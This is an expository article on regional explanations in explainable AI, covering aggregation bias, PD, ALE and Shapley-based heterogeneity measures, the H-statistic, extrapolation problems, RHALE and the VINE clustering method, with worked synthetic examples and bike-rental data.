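# Regional explanations: interpreting the instances on which a model departs from its overall behaviour

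## What a regional explanation is

A regional explanation describes how a machine learning model behaves on one part of its data, usually a part where it behaves differently than it does overall. The idea comes from explainable AI, the field that tries to make the predictions of complex models understandable to people. Most of the work concerns tabular data, in which each row is an instance and each column is a feature. In data from a bike-rental scheme, for example, an instance might be one hour, with temperature and wind speed as features. A region is the set of instances that satisfy a stated rule, such as "non-working days above 20 degrees".

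Regional explanations sit between two older kinds, global and local. In *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018) describe global interpretability as being able to follow the whole logic of a model, and local interpretability as being able to understand only the reasons for a specific decision. In practice, a global explanation summarises all instances, often as an average, which can hide the instances on which the model behaves differently.

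### An average that fits no instance

Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*, work through a small artificial case. Three features, x1, x2 and x3, vary independently and uniformly between −1 and 1. The outcome y follows this rule, plus some random noise:

y = 3·x1 + x3, if x3 is above 0

y = −3·x1 + x3, otherwise

The feature x2 has no effect on the outcome. Herbinger and colleagues drew 500 instances and trained a small neural network on them. The network learned the rule well, accounting for 94% of the variance of the outcome in 10,000 fresh instances. Yet the curve showing the average effect of x1 on the network's predictions was almost horizontal.

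Raising x1 by 0.1 moves the prediction by about 0.3 for nearly every instance, but upwards for half of them and downwards for the other half. These movements cancel in the average, so anyone who saw only that curve would conclude that the network ignores x1. Herbinger and colleagues use the term "aggregation bias" for this mismatch between an average effect and the instances it is supposed to represent. The usual cause is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one feature depends on the value of another (here x3). An additive model, whose prediction is a sum of one curve per feature, can't have this mismatch because each feature has the same effect on every instance.

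### ICE, PD, ALE and Shapley values

Four ways of expressing a feature's effect are common in this literature. The artificial case is simple enough that all four can be computed by hand from the rule, ignoring the noise and the network's small errors.

An individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve plots the model's prediction for one instance as one feature varies and the instance's other features stay fixed. For an instance with x3 = 0.5, the ICE curve of x1 is the rising line 3·x1 + 0.5, and for one with x3 = −0.5 it is the falling line −3·x1 − 0.5.

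The partial dependence (PD) curve is the average of the ICE curves of all n instances:

PD(v) = (1/n) · Σ f(v, other features of instance i)

where f is the model and v the value given to the feature of interest. With half of the slopes at +3, half at −3, and x3 averaging zero, PD(v) is 0 for every v. That is the flat curve.

PD's second weakness is that it pairs every value of a feature with every instance, even when the combination could not occur. *VINE* (Britton, 2019) gives the example of health records, where drawing the curve for height requires predictions for children who are six feet tall, and these predictions may be outlandish. Accumulated local effects (ALE) curves avoid this by dividing the feature's range into narrow intervals and using, within each interval, only the instances whose value lies there. For each of these instances, one computes how much the prediction changes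 from the lower edge of the interval to the upper edge. One then averages the changes within each interval and adds the averages from left to right to form the curve. Because ALE still averages over instances, opposite effects can cancel. For x1 between 0.2 and 0.3, the changes are +0.3 for about half of the instances and −0.3 for the others, so the ALE curve is flat as well.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide a single prediction among the features. To calculate them, one reveals the features of an instance one at a time, records how much the expected prediction changes at each step, and averages these changes over all possible orders. For example, an instance with x1 = 0.5 and x3 = 0.5 has a prediction of 2, while the average prediction over all instances is 0. If x1 is revealed first, the expected prediction stays at 0 because the PD curve is flat, and revealing x3 then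 adds 2. If x3 is revealed first, it adds 0.5 and x1 then adds 1.5. The Shapley value is therefore 0.75 for x1 and 1.25 for x3. For an instance with the same x1 but x3 = −0.5, the Shapley value of x1 is −0.75. Over the data, the Shapley values of x1 again average to zero. A popular importance score based on SHAP (a widely used family of methods for approximating Shapley values) drops the signs before averaging, which shows that x1 matters but not the direction of its effect.

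### The bike-sharing data, and what global and local explanations leave out

The same problem appears in a less extreme form in real data. Several regional methods use a public table of bike rentals. After removing some redundant columns, Britton has 17,379 hourly records, each with the number of bikes rented and 11 features, including the hour, temperature, wind speed and whether the day is a working day. Herbinger and colleagues use a version from a different source, so figures from the two papers are not directly comparable.

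A global explanation of a model trained on these data might be that warm weather raises ridership. Britton worries that this could be irrelevant on days of pouring rain. A local explanation might be that a temperature of 75°F added 60 rentals to the prediction for one particular day, which doesn't show what temperature does on any other day. Reading more local explanations helps little, since, as Britton remarks, nobody could realistically debug a model by looking at ten of them from a table of 100,000 records. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2021) add in *Learning Groupwise Explanations for Black-Box Models* that people who have understood one instance will apply its explanation to new ones, and will easily apply it to the wrong ones unless somebody has defined where it holds. The rule that defines a region is therefore as important as the explanation of that region.

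The standard illustration is the effect of the hour of the day on ridership. In Britton's plot, the PD curve has large bumps at the morning and evening rush hours, while on weekends and holidays ridership climbs steadily and less sharply. The Munich Center for Machine Learning (MCML), where several of Herbinger's co-authors work, describes the effect differently in a piece for general readers, *From Global to Regional Explanations* (2026). In that account, commuters peak at 8am and 6pm and weekend riders around lunchtime, so the average curve, which has a confusing bump around midday, fits neither group well.

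These two accounts don't quite agree. In Britton's, the average is roughly right about working days and wrong about the rest, while in MCML's it is wrong about everyone. Since around five days in seven are working days, the commuters' peaks should survive the averaging, so MCML has probably simplified. The disagreement still matters because it corresponds to two different ideas of what regional explanations are for.

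### Britton's definition

Britton proposed a distinct category of "regional explanations", which describe how a model treats an important subset of instances. The category would include several existing methods and a new one that groups instances with similarly shaped ICE curves. Britton suggests thinking of a regional explanation as an exception to global behaviour, so that the PD curve applies unless an instance falls into a particular cluster. The formal definition requires an explanation to meet at least one of two criteria.

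- **Finding the region.** An algorithm identifies a region of the data in which many instances share a behaviour, and a short description of the region accompanies it.
- **Describing the behaviour.** The explanation describes the behaviour that these instances share.

The words "at least one" make the definition much looser than the talk of exceptions suggests. It includes tools that let an analyst pick out subsets by hand, such as GridViz, which Google built to compare slices of data in a model that predicted clicks on advertisements. No algorithm found those slices, but Britton counts the tool because it displays how the model does on each. Britton concedes that the model may not treat an analyst's slices differently, which is a drawback.

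Anchors, a method that Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2018, also qualifies, but it describes the region much better than the model's behaviour there. An anchor is a rule on a few features such that any instance satisfying it will very probably receive the same prediction, whatever its other features are. If the only question in the artificial case is whether the prediction is positive, "x1 above 0 and x3 above 0" is a perfect anchor that covers a quarter of the instances. The region is clear, but a reader learns only that predictions there are positive, not that they rise with x1 at a slope of 3 or that the slope reverses once x3 drops below zero. Britton accordingly calls the behaviour that such rules define very coarse. Gao and colleagues also object that anchors give no insight into the relative importance of the features and are not guaranteed to apply to a large percentage of instances.

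The criteria don't require a regional explanation to differ from the global one. Britton says only that a regional explanation is of particular interest when it does. In the artificial case, the PD curve of x1 is flat in the region "x2 above 0", just as it is on the whole data, because x2 plays no role. Whether a report of that flat curve counts as a regional explanation depends on what "shared behaviour" means. If it means the average behaviour of the region, the report counts but is worthless. If it means that the instances respond alike, the report doesn't count, because half of their slopes still go up and half go down. Britton surely intends the second meaning, but applying it requires a measure of how alike the responses are and a decision about how alike is enough, and the criteria supply neither.

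A stricter definition could require both criteria and also a departure from the global behaviour. Requiring both criteria would exclude hand-picked slices, and also anchors if a single predicted value is too little to count as a behaviour. Those exclusions seem reasonable. Requiring a departure is harder to defend. Some methods divide up all of the data, and if one of the resulting pieces resembled the average, it would be odd to say that the method had explained every piece regionally except that one.

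### Exceptions and partitions

Britton describes a general rule with exceptions. Ma takes a similar approach in a master's thesis from the same year, *Explain Variable Influence in Black-box Models through Pattern Mining* (2019), looking for subgroups in which a feature has an exceptional influence. For example, in a model of personal income, gender might matter unusually much for married people. Exceptions can overlap, and most of the data may match none of them. Britton simulates a person using such explanations to predict the model's output. The simulation uses the ordinary PD curve for an instance that matches no exception, and averages the predictions of the matching exceptions' curves when there are several.

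A general rule with exceptions is appealing because the reader only has to learn one curve per feature and a few caveats. But this only works if the rule is about right for most instances, and in the artificial case it is right for almost none. The rule there is that x1 has no effect, with exceptions for when x3 is above 0 and when it is not, so the exceptions cover every instance.

If the slope of x1 is instead +3 only when x3 exceeds 0.8, and −3 otherwise, then nine in ten instances have a slope of −3 and the average slope is −2.4. "x1 lowers the prediction, except when x3 is above 0.8" is then a good explanation. But no instance has a slope of −2.4, because the exceptions raise the average. A reader would be better served by the curve for the other nine tenths than by the curve for all instances, which Britton's procedure falls back on.

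Herbinger and colleagues instead partition the feature space into regions, so that every instance belongs to exactly one. Their regional curves replace the global curve, whereas Britton's only qualify it. In the artificial case, a single cut at about x3 = 0 is enough, with a slope of +3 on one side and −3 on the other. *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation* (2023) also uses a partition, with a simple model in each region to imitate the complex one. In *CohEx*, Meng, Liu and colleagues (2024) explicitly require disjoint regions, arguing that overlap would make it difficult to describe what a region represents.

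Gao and colleagues let an instance belong partly to several groups, with shares that add up to one, so the groups still cover every instance. They divide a table of cars and their fuel consumption into four groups. American cars with large cylinders make up 43% of the total, while American cars with small cylinders, Japanese cars with small displacement and European cars with small acceleration make up 19% each. The first group is the largest, but the framework doesn't treat it as the normal case from which the others deviate.

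A partition lets the reader find the explanation that applies to any instance. It also makes "regional" a matter of degree. Meng and colleagues point out that a single region produces the global explanation, and that one region per instance produces the local ones. *Model Agnostic Multilevel Explanations* (2020) covers this range with a tree that has local explanations as its leaves, the global explanation as its root and disjoint clusters at the levels between.

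The drawback is that someone has to choose how many regions to have. More regions represent their members better but take longer to read, as Herbinger and colleagues acknowledge. Splitting the data makes explanations trustworthy again, as MCML writes, but only to the extent that it removes the interactions, and in practice people stop splitting well before all the interactions are gone.

For the bike data the choice hardly matters, because "rentals peak at the rush hours, except on non-working days" and "rentals peak at the rush hours on working days and rise gradually on other days" mean the same thing to a reader. It matters more when no group is large enough to count as the normal case, or when the model behaves uniformly except in one small region, which a full partition would be a cumbersome way to point out.

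### Other names for the same thing, or nearly

"Cohort explanation" is the most common alternative term. Meng and colleagues treat it as a synonym of regional explanation, as do Herbinger and colleagues, who also use "subgroup explanation". *Interpreting Inflammation Prediction Model via Tag-based Cohort Explanation* (2024) also equates cohorts with subgroups, and describes both as groups of instances with shared characteristics. This emphasis is slightly different, since patients may share an age bracket without the model behaving similarly on them. Gao and colleagues use "groupwise" for a partition whose borders may be soft. Ma uses "meso-level" for something finer than a global interpretation and more general than a local one, and Ma's groups are exceptions.

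A few labels are easier to misread. *ReasonX* (2026) describes research on "group explanations" as concerned with similar instances that have the same predictions, which is narrower than a region. In the artificial case, the prediction depends on x1 in the same way for all instances with x3 above 0, but their predictions range from −3 to 4, so they would not form a group in this sense. "Glocal" has at least two uses. *Glocal Explanations of Expected Goal Models in Soccer* (2023) applies it to explanations for a group of observations, but also cites earlier work in which it means building a global explanation from many local ones.

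Another view is that no third category is needed. According to *Interpretability of machine learning based prediction models in healthcare* (2020), an explanation of a patient subgroup can be classed as global if one treats the subgroup as a small population, or as local if one collects the explanations of its individual members. This is hard to dispute as a point about classification, but the two procedures don't always give the same result. They agree for PD curves, since the average of the ICE curves in the region "x3 above 0" is the PD curve of that region. For Shapley values they differ. The share of x1 for an instance with x1 = 0.5 in that region is 0.75 when computed against the whole data, as above, but 1.5 when computed using only instances from the region, where x1 no longer interacts with anything. This is why Meng and colleagues object to simply averaging local explanations. Information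 from outside the region leaks into them, so two models that behave identically within a region can receive different explanations for it.

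## Measuring how far instances depart from the average

Britton's definition leaves open how to measure the similarity of instances' responses, and many later methods use a variance. They express a feature's effect on each instance as a number or a curve, subtract the average effect and square the difference. The result depends heavily on how one defines the effect on an instance. The raw ICE curve, the obvious choice, gives a large variance even when the feature has the same effect on every instance.

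### Main effects and interactions

To separate what should count from what shouldn't, one can write the model as a sum of simpler functions. This is the functional ANOVA decomposition (unrelated, despite the name, to the statistical test that compares group means). For a model f with p features it reads:

f(x) = g0 + Σ gj(xj) + Σ gjk(xj, xk) + … + g12…p(x1, …, xp)

Here g0 is a constant and each gj is a curve for one feature, known as its main effect. Each gjk is what a pair of features adds beyond their two curves, and further terms cover three features, four features and so on. The last term involves every feature and equals whatever the other terms leave out, so the sum is exact for any model. An additive model has only the constant and the main effects.

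The same model can be decomposed in many ways, since adding a constant to one term and subtracting it from another leaves the total unchanged. If the features are independent, requiring each term to average to zero over any one of its features leaves only one possible decomposition. Dependent features need a more complicated condition. Herbinger and colleagues never calculate the terms for a real model; their proofs require only that such a decomposition exists.

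Their worked example is f = x1 + x2 + x3 + x1·x2, with three independent features spread uniformly between −1 and 1. The constant is 0, the main effects are x1, x2 and x3, and the only interaction is x1·x2. In the artificial case from the previous section, where the slope of x1 is +3 or −3 depending on the sign of x3, the main effect of x3 is x3 and everything else is interaction. Since x1 has no main effect, its flat PD curve was useless even though it showed the main effect accurately.

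### Centring the curves

In the worked example, the ICE curve of x1 for one instance is

v + x2 + x3 + v·x2

where v is the value given to x1, and x2 and x3 are the instance's own values. Take two instances that both have x2 = 0.5, one with x3 = −1 and the other with x3 = 1. Their curves are 1.5·v − 0.5 and 1.5·v + 1.5. Raising x1 does exactly the same thing to both predictions, yet the curves are two units apart everywhere.

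Over all instances, the mean squared distance between the raw curves and their average is 7/9. The main effects of x2 and x3 contribute 1/3 each, and the interaction contributes only 1/9. Without the interaction, the model would be additive and x1 would have the same effect on every instance, but the mean squared distance would still be 2/3.

Centring removes this by subtracting each ICE curve's average height from the curve. In the example, the average height is x2 + x3 because v averages to zero, so the centred curve is v + v·x2. The two instances above now have the same curve, 1.5·v.

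Heterogeneity is then the squared distance between the centred curves and their mean, added up over the instances and over a grid of values of the feature:

L(v) = Σ [h(v, i) − h̄(v)]², summed over the instances i in the region

H = Σ L(v), summed over the grid values v

where h(v, i) is the centred effect for instance i and h̄(v) is the average of these effects. The region can be the whole data. If it restricts the range of the feature itself, one has to centre the curves again within that range and use only the grid values that lie there.

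The average centred curve in the example is v, because x2 averages to zero, so each instance deviates from the average by v·x2. The mean of x2² is 1/3 for a uniform feature between −1 and 1, so the mean squared deviation at a given v is v²/3. This is 1/3 at v = −1 and zero at v = 0, where all the centred curves cross. Its average over the whole range is 1/9, which equals the part of the raw spread that came from the interaction. The heterogeneity of x2 is also 1/9, because the two features share the interaction, and the heterogeneity of x3 is zero.

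These figures are averages, whereas the formula of Herbinger and colleagues is a sum, so H grows with the number of instances and the fineness of the grid. That is harmless when comparing ways of dividing the same data but awkward when reporting a result. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) instead takes the square root of the average, which puts the measure in the units of the prediction. In the example this gives 1/3, the typical distance of an instance's centred curve from the average curve. The paper also proves that, if the feature is independent of the others in the region, the square of this measure is the smallest mean squared error that any single curve for the feature can achieve there. Drawing a better average curve therefore won't help when the heterogeneity is high.

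In the artificial case, the centred curves of x1 are 3·v and −3·v, their average is zero, and the mean squared deviation is 3. The variance of the predictions is 3⅓. A description that gives each feature one curve therefore leaves out about 90% of the variance.

### The local decomposability axiom

Herbinger and colleagues state in general terms what centring achieves. Their local decomposability axiom is a condition on how one defines the effect of feature j on an instance. When one breaks that effect down by functional ANOVA, it may contain only the main effect of j and interactions that involve j:

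h(v, i) = gj(v) + Σ g(v, other features of instance i)

where the sum runs over all interaction terms that include j. Raw ICE curves violate the axiom because they also contain the main effects of other features, such as the x2 + x3 above, and any interactions among those other features. Centred ICE curves satisfy it.

The theorem follows in one step. The main effect gj(v) is the same for every instance, so subtracting the average removes it, and the loss L(v) depends only on interactions with feature j. A feature with a steep or highly nonlinear curve therefore has zero heterogeneity if the curve has the same shape for every instance. A similar theorem in *REPID* (Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio, 2022) covers only centred ICE curves. This one holds for any effect that satisfies the axiom, including those behind ALE curves and Shapley values.

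### The same departure in three currencies

For ALE, the local effect is the slope of the prediction with respect to the feature, at the instance's actual value. One estimates it from the changes in prediction across the intervals used to build the ALE curve. Slopes need no centring, because adding a constant to a curve does not change its slope. For Shapley values, the local effect is the Shapley value itself. There is no average curve to start from, so Herbinger and colleagues fit a smooth curve to the plot of Shapley values against the feature's values and measure the spread around it.

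The table applies the three definitions to x1 in the worked example.

| Method | Local effect of x1 | Deviation from the average | Mean squared deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PD | x1 + x1·x2 | x1·x2 | 1/9 |
| ALE | 1 + x2 | x2 | 1/3 |
| Shapley | x1 + ½·x1·x2 | ½·x1·x2 | 1/36 |

The figures differ by a factor of up to twelve for the same model and interaction, so heterogeneities calculated with different methods can't be compared. The ALE figure is also in different units, since it is a squared slope. Its deviation doesn't depend on x1, so ALE heterogeneity is the same over the whole range, while PD heterogeneity is zero in the middle, where the curves cross, and largest at the ends.

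The Shapley figure is a quarter of the PD figure because a Shapley value splits each interaction equally among the features involved, while PD and ALE give every interaction full weight. Each feature receives half of a two-feature interaction and a third of a three-feature one. Interactions among many features therefore add little to the heterogeneity that Shapley values show for any one of them, and a method based on these values can overlook such interactions.

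ALE has a different limitation: it can miss an interaction that occurs at a jump in the prediction. In the artificial case, the prediction has a slope of 1 in x3 everywhere except at x3 = 0, where it jumps by up to 6 depending on x1. Slopes taken at the instances' own values all equal 1, so on the exact rule x3 would have no heterogeneity, even though the jump is the whole interaction. Differences across an interval include the jump, but only in the interval that contains zero. With centred ICE curves, x3 has a heterogeneity of 3, the same as x1.

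### The H-statistic

An older and better-known measure of interaction is the H-statistic, which Jerome Friedman and Bogdan Popescu introduced in 2008. For a pair of features, one computes a PD surface, which is the average prediction for each combination of their two values, and subtracts the two separate PD curves. If the features don't interact, nothing is left. The statistic is the variance of what is left divided by the variance of the surface:

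H² = variance of (surface − curve of xj − curve of xk) / variance of surface

All three are centred. This H² is unrelated to the H above. For x1 and x2 in the worked example, the surface is x1 + x2 + x1·x2, which has a variance of 7/9. Subtracting the curves leaves x1·x2, which has a variance of 1/9, so H² is 1/7, or about 0.14.

The weakness of H² is that its denominator contains the main effects. Shrinking the main effects of x1 and x2 to a tenth of their size, with the interaction unchanged, raises H² from 0.14 to 0.94, while the heterogeneity of x1 stays at 1/9. Both H² values are correct, because H² measures the share of two features' joint effect that is due to interaction. But people tend to use it to identify the strongest interaction, and it is a poor guide to that.

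The simulation in *REPID* shows how this affects a ranking. The REPID method searches for regions in which one feature's ICE curves are alike, and it scores another feature by how much splitting the data on that feature reduces the heterogeneity of the curves. Herbinger and colleagues drew 1,000 instances of four independent features, all uniform between −1 and 1. The outcome was the sum of the four features plus x1·x2, x2·x3, x1·x3 and x1·x2·x3, with a little noise. They fitted a linear model with exactly these terms, so that the true interactions were known, and repeated the experiment 30 times. Each time they scored how strongly x2 interacts with each of the other features. x1 and x3 should tie and x4 should score zero, and on average every measure they tried gave this result.

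They then changed the setting in three ways and tested two more indices alongside REPID and the H-statistic. Their own SHAP index adds up the interaction parts of the instances' Shapley values. An index by Greenwell and colleagues is based on how much the variation of one feature's PD curve changes with the value of the other feature. The table gives the average ranking of x1 against x3 as partners of x2.

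| Change to the setting | Correct ranking | REPID | H-statistic | Greenwell's index | SHAP index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main effect of x1 cut from 1 to 0.1 | tie | tie | x1 higher | x1 lower | tie |
| All main effects cut to 0.1, x1·x2 doubled | x1 higher | x1 higher | tie | x1 higher | x1 higher |
| Correlation of 0.9 between x1 and x2 | tie | tie | x1 lower | tie | x1 higher |

The first two failures follow from the formula for H². With a smaller main effect of x1, H² for x1 and x2 rises from 0.14 to about 0.25, while H² for x2 and x3 stays at 0.14. In the second setting, the values are about 0.99 and 0.94, so close to the maximum of 1 that the doubling of one interaction barely affects the measure. Greenwell's index is wrong in the opposite direction in the first setting because its numerator includes main effects.

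The test is small and comes from REPID's own developers. The choice of a linear model also affects the third row more than it seems to, as the discussion of correlated features below will show. But the H-statistic's dependence on main effects follows from its formula. It also appeared in a harder test with ten features and non-linear effects, where the H-statistic usually missed a real interaction between x1 and x2 in one of the models. Herbinger and colleagues suggest that the large main effect of x1 masked the interaction. With a support vector machine, the H-statistic was fairly high for some pairs involving x10, which has no influence on the outcome, presumably because the denominator was close to zero.

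Another version of the H-statistic measures the interaction of one feature with all the others together and divides it by the variance of the whole prediction. When features are independent, its numerator equals the PD-based heterogeneity, so the two approaches differ less than the criticism implies. In the worked example, this version gives (1/9)/(10/9), or 0.1, for x1.

Neither kind of H-statistic identifies a region. A value of 0.14 for x1 and x2 doesn't show whether x1 matters more or less when x2 is high, or where the change occurs. Heterogeneity alone doesn't show this either, but it is a sum over instances, so one can calculate it for any candidate region. Tree-splitting methods use it to compare the total before and after dividing the data. One can also recompute an H-statistic in each part, but the denominator then changes from part to part, so the shares can't be meaningfully added.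 Neither measure has a natural threshold for a strong interaction. Herbinger and colleagues get one for heterogeneity by comparing it with the values from models trained on shuffled outcomes.

### Instances that could not exist

So far the features have been independent, except in the third row of that table. In *Fast and Accurate Regional Effect Plots for Automated Tabular Data Analysis*, Gkolemis, Dalamagas and colleagues (2024) set x3 equal to x1 in every instance of the artificial case. The slope of x1 is then +3 for every instance with a positive x1 and −3 for every instance with a negative one. Instances with the same x1 always have the same response, so one V-shaped curve describes all instances.

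The PD curve is still flat. Drawing an ICE curve for an instance with x1 = x3 = 0.8 means moving x1 down to −0.8 while x3 stays at 0.8, a combination that no instance has. The ICE curves are the same two crossing lines as in the independent case, so the heterogeneity is again 3. A method that relies on it will still divide the data at x3 = 0. This is the extrapolation problem, in which the measured heterogeneity is large but no real instance shows it.

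Gkolemis and colleagues count the two regions as an error. That seems right if the purpose is to describe how predictions vary over the available data. However, the model does contain the interaction. If it were later applied to data in which x1 and x3 no longer varied together, the slope of x1 would depend on x3 as the ICE curves indicate. Someone auditing the model before deployment might want to know that.

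A flexible model creates a further difficulty because its predictions for impossible combinations, which are unlike anything it was trained on, are more or less arbitrary. Herbinger and colleagues tested how much this matters by varying the correlation between x1 and x3 in the artificial case, with 1,000 instances and 30 repetitions. They recorded which feature their splitting method chose first, where the correct choice was x3. Up to a correlation of 0.7, it chose x3 every time with all three kinds of effect. At 0.9, with a neural network as the model, it chose x3 in 70% of the runs with PD, 97% with Shapley values and 100% with ALE. With an additive model that included the correct interaction, the figure for PD was 97%.

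This result seems to conflict with a theorem in *REPID* that correlations between the feature of interest and the other features do not influence the splitting. The proof is that L(v) holds the feature at a fixed value, so its covariance with the other features never enters the formula. That is correct, but the formula uses predictions from a fitted model, and correlation leaves parts of the feature space without data to fit. The simulation in *REPID* could not reveal this problem because it used a correctly specified linear model, which extrapolates almost perfectly. The third row of the table above therefore shows that REPID handles correlated features when the fitted model extrapolates well.

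### What it costs to avoid extrapolation

ALE's narrow intervals largely avoid the problem, and ALE also needs fewer predictions than PD. For one feature, ALE needs 2·n predictions and PD needs K·n, where n is the number of instances and K is the number of grid values (Apley and Zhu, 2016, *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*). With 10,000 instances and 50 grid values, ALE needs 20,000 predictions and PD needs 500,000.

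Each instance contributes only one slope, at its own value, instead of a whole curve, so the spread in an interval depends on the few instances that lie there. Wider intervals contain more instances but introduce another error. In the case where x3 equals x1, an interval from −0.1 to 0.1 contains instances with slopes of −3 and +3. These slopes have a variance of 9 only because the interval straddles the point of the V, even though nothing in the model varies between instances with the same x1.

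Gkolemis, Dalamagas and colleagues (2023), in *RHALE*, developed a robust variant of ALE to deal with this. RHALE (robust and heterogeneity-aware ALE) chooses intervals of unequal width, weighing the error from wide intervals against the noise from narrow ones, and reports the standard deviation of the slopes alongside the average effect. For finding regions, Gkolemis and colleagues later used the variance instead, weighted by the width of each interval:

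H = Σ (width of interval) · (variance of the slopes within it)

In the worked example, the variance is 1/3 in every interval and the interval widths add up to 2, so H is 2/3. When x3 equals x1, RHALE recovers the V-shaped curve with no heterogeneity and finds no regions.

RHALE obtains the slopes by differentiating the model once for each instance. For a neural network, this takes about as long as making the predictions once. On 10,000 instances and a network of 20 layers, Gkolemis and colleagues needed less than 15 seconds to produce the regional plots for one feature, against about one minute with ALE and four minutes with PD. They left out Shapley values, which took more than 30 minutes even for fairly light models. RHALE requires a differentiable model, which rules out random forests and boosted trees because their predictions change in steps and have a slope of zero almost everywhere.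 These are among the most popular models for tabular data. RHALE also misses jumps in the predictions, as described above.

Conditional Shapley values can also avoid impossible combinations of feature values. The usual Shapley value averages over all the values that the unrevealed features take in the data, but the conditional version averages only over those that fit the revealed features. This requires estimating how the features depend on one another, which is hard, particularly when there are many features.

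Heterogeneity computed from conditional Shapley values avoids impossible instances, but it no longer measures how the model's use of x1 varies between instances. When x3 equals x1, revealing either feature reveals the other, so the two always receive equal shares. An instance with x1 = x3 = 0.5 has a prediction of 2, compared with an average of 1.5, and each feature receives 0.25. The shares would still be equal if the model used only x3 and ignored x1.

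*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* keeps PD as the default because it uses PD only to locate regions, and a genuine interaction will raise the heterogeneity even when the curves are biased. It recommends RHALE for strongly correlated features. It also describes a problem that arises with any choice of local effect. If x1 interacts with x2, and x4 is strongly correlated with x2, then splitting the data on x4 lowers the heterogeneity of x1 almost as much as splitting it on x2. The two splits produce regions with nearly the same instances but different descriptions, and the data may not show which description is right.

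## Grouping instances by the shape of their response curves

Heterogeneity shows how much instances differ in their response to a feature, but not which of them respond alike. One way to find out is to group ICE curves of similar shape and then look for something the instances in each group have in common. Britton built VINE (Visual INteraction Effects) on this idea, and other researchers have applied the same idea to Shapley values and similar scores.

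### The four steps of VINE

VINE takes one feature at a time and does the following:

1. Compute the ICE curve of every instance.
2. Cluster the curves by their slopes.
3. For each cluster, fit a decision tree with a single split to separate its members from all other instances. The split supplies a rule, such as "x3 above 0".
4. Merge clusters whose rules use the same feature and direction and nearly the same threshold.

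VINE then draws the average curve of each remaining cluster over the PD curve and shows the cluster's rule beside its curve. In the artificial case, where the slope of x1 is +3 or −3 depending on the sign of x3, step 2 should produce a rising cluster and a falling one, and step 3 should find the cut at about x3 = 0.

For step 2, Britton tried five clustering algorithms, judged the results by eye and chose agglomerative clustering, which starts with each curve in its own cluster and repeatedly joins the two closest clusters. An alternative called Birch ran about 2.5 times faster but separated the clusters less cleanly.

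Defining "closest" was harder. Britton found that the straight-line distance between curves produced groups that a person would clearly recognise as inappropriate. The likely cause is that this distance is affected by the height of the curves, as is the variance of raw ICE curves. In the worked example f = x1 + x2 + x3 + x1·x2, the parallel curves 1.5·v − 0.5 and 1.5·v + 1.5 have a mean squared distance of 4. The curves 1.5·v − 0.5 and 0.5·v − 0.5 have different slopes but a mean squared distance of only 1/3, so a method based on this distance would group them instead of the parallel pair.

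Comparing the slopes solves this. Britton also liked the groups produced by dynamic time warping, which stretches one curve along the axis to match another, but could not find a fast implementation. Comparing slopes took no longer than computing straight-line distances.

Speed matters because agglomerative clustering needs the distance between every pair of curves. The amount of computation is proportional to K·N², where K is the number of features and N the number of instances. The 17,379 bike records give about 151 million pairs per feature, and 50,000 records would give 1.25 billion. Britton warns that tables with more than 50,000 records take at least several minutes and may need a lot of memory.

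Step 4 merges similar clusters because Britton knew of no way to tell in advance how many clusters a feature needs. Some features had five or more distinct patterns, while others gave several clusters with almost the same rule. VINE merges two clusters if their thresholds differ by no more than 5% of the feature's range. (Britton's text says the range of the feature being plotted, but presumably means the feature in the rule.) A merged cluster's rule was usually more accurate than the original clusters' rules were on average.

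### Findings in the bike data

Britton applied VINE to a gradient boosting model that adds up the predictions of 300 small decision trees. VINE identified non-working days as the familiar exception to the rush-hour peaks, and nobody had to suspect beforehand that working days mattered.

The results for the "feels like" temperature are less obvious. The PD curve has a large spike in ridership at around 75°F. VINE's results show that the spike is higher in the late afternoon and evening, while morning and early afternoon ridership stays mostly flat until it gets very hot. On winter days, the spike is especially high and comes at a lower temperature. Britton suggests that a company looking only at the PD curve might reduce its fleet in winter and miss some very profitable warm days.

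Before acting on this, the company should count the warm winter days in the data. An ICE curve for a cold January day extends to summer temperatures, so part of the winter curve may be based on combinations that are rare or absent in the training data.

In Britton's debugging example, an early version of VINE, applied to a model that used both month and season, showed unusually low predicted ridership for "spring" records dated July to December. Britton points out that this combination is impossible, and suggests adding a check on incoming data or, more likely, dropping one of the two features.

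However, a check on incoming data might not catch anything. A VINE rule has only one condition, so the rule here was probably just "season is spring", and the months from July to December were part of the horizontal axis. In that case, VINE itself created the impossible records by changing the month of real spring records while keeping their season fixed. Dropping a feature is still sensible advice, and Britton's final model doesn't use the month. But the low ridership was an artefact of extrapolation, noticeable only because spring in December is absurd. An implausible combination of temperature and wind speed would be much harder to spot.

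### Two tests of the rules

Britton tested VINE on the bike data and two much smaller datasets, diabetes progression (442 instances) and Boston house prices (506 instances). Each dataset had its own gradient boosting model.

A decision tree will return some rule even for a meaningless cluster, so Britton tested whether the rules describe anything real. Britton had VINE form five clusters per feature and compared the members of each cluster with the instances that satisfied its rule. As a baseline, Britton divided the data into five random clusters and fitted rules to them. The rules for VINE's clusters were far more accurate.

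This test is easy to pass. Random clusters have no connection to any feature, so almost any sensible grouping would beat them, including one that ignored the model and sorted the bike records by season. Passing the test shows that a cluster's members have some feature in common, but not that their response curves have similar shapes.

The other test compared the rules with the H-statistic. If a feature interacts strongly with three others, the rules for its clusters should tend to include one of them. Britton counted how often they did and compared this with the share expected if the rules included features at random.

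| | Bike rentals | Boston house prices | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules naming a top-three interacting feature | 65.7% | 64.2% | 60.5% |
| Expected by chance | 27.3% | 23.1% | 30% |

The rules do at least twice as well as chance, which is calculated as three divided by the number of features. If a rule can't include the plotted feature, the chance figures should be slightly higher, at 30%, 25% and 33%, but this makes little difference. The results come from a single run, and Britton notes that they vary between runs.

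About a third of the rules name some other feature. These aren't necessarily mistakes, because large main effects can push a real interaction down the H-statistic's ranking. An interaction may also be strong only in a narrow range, as Britton points out. The test therefore supports VINE in general but doesn't show which of its rules to trust.

### The gap between a cluster and its rule

VINE describes each cluster to the reader with a rule, but the instances that satisfy the rule are seldom exactly those in the cluster. The plotted curve is the average over the cluster, but the reader will apply it to every instance that satisfies the rule.

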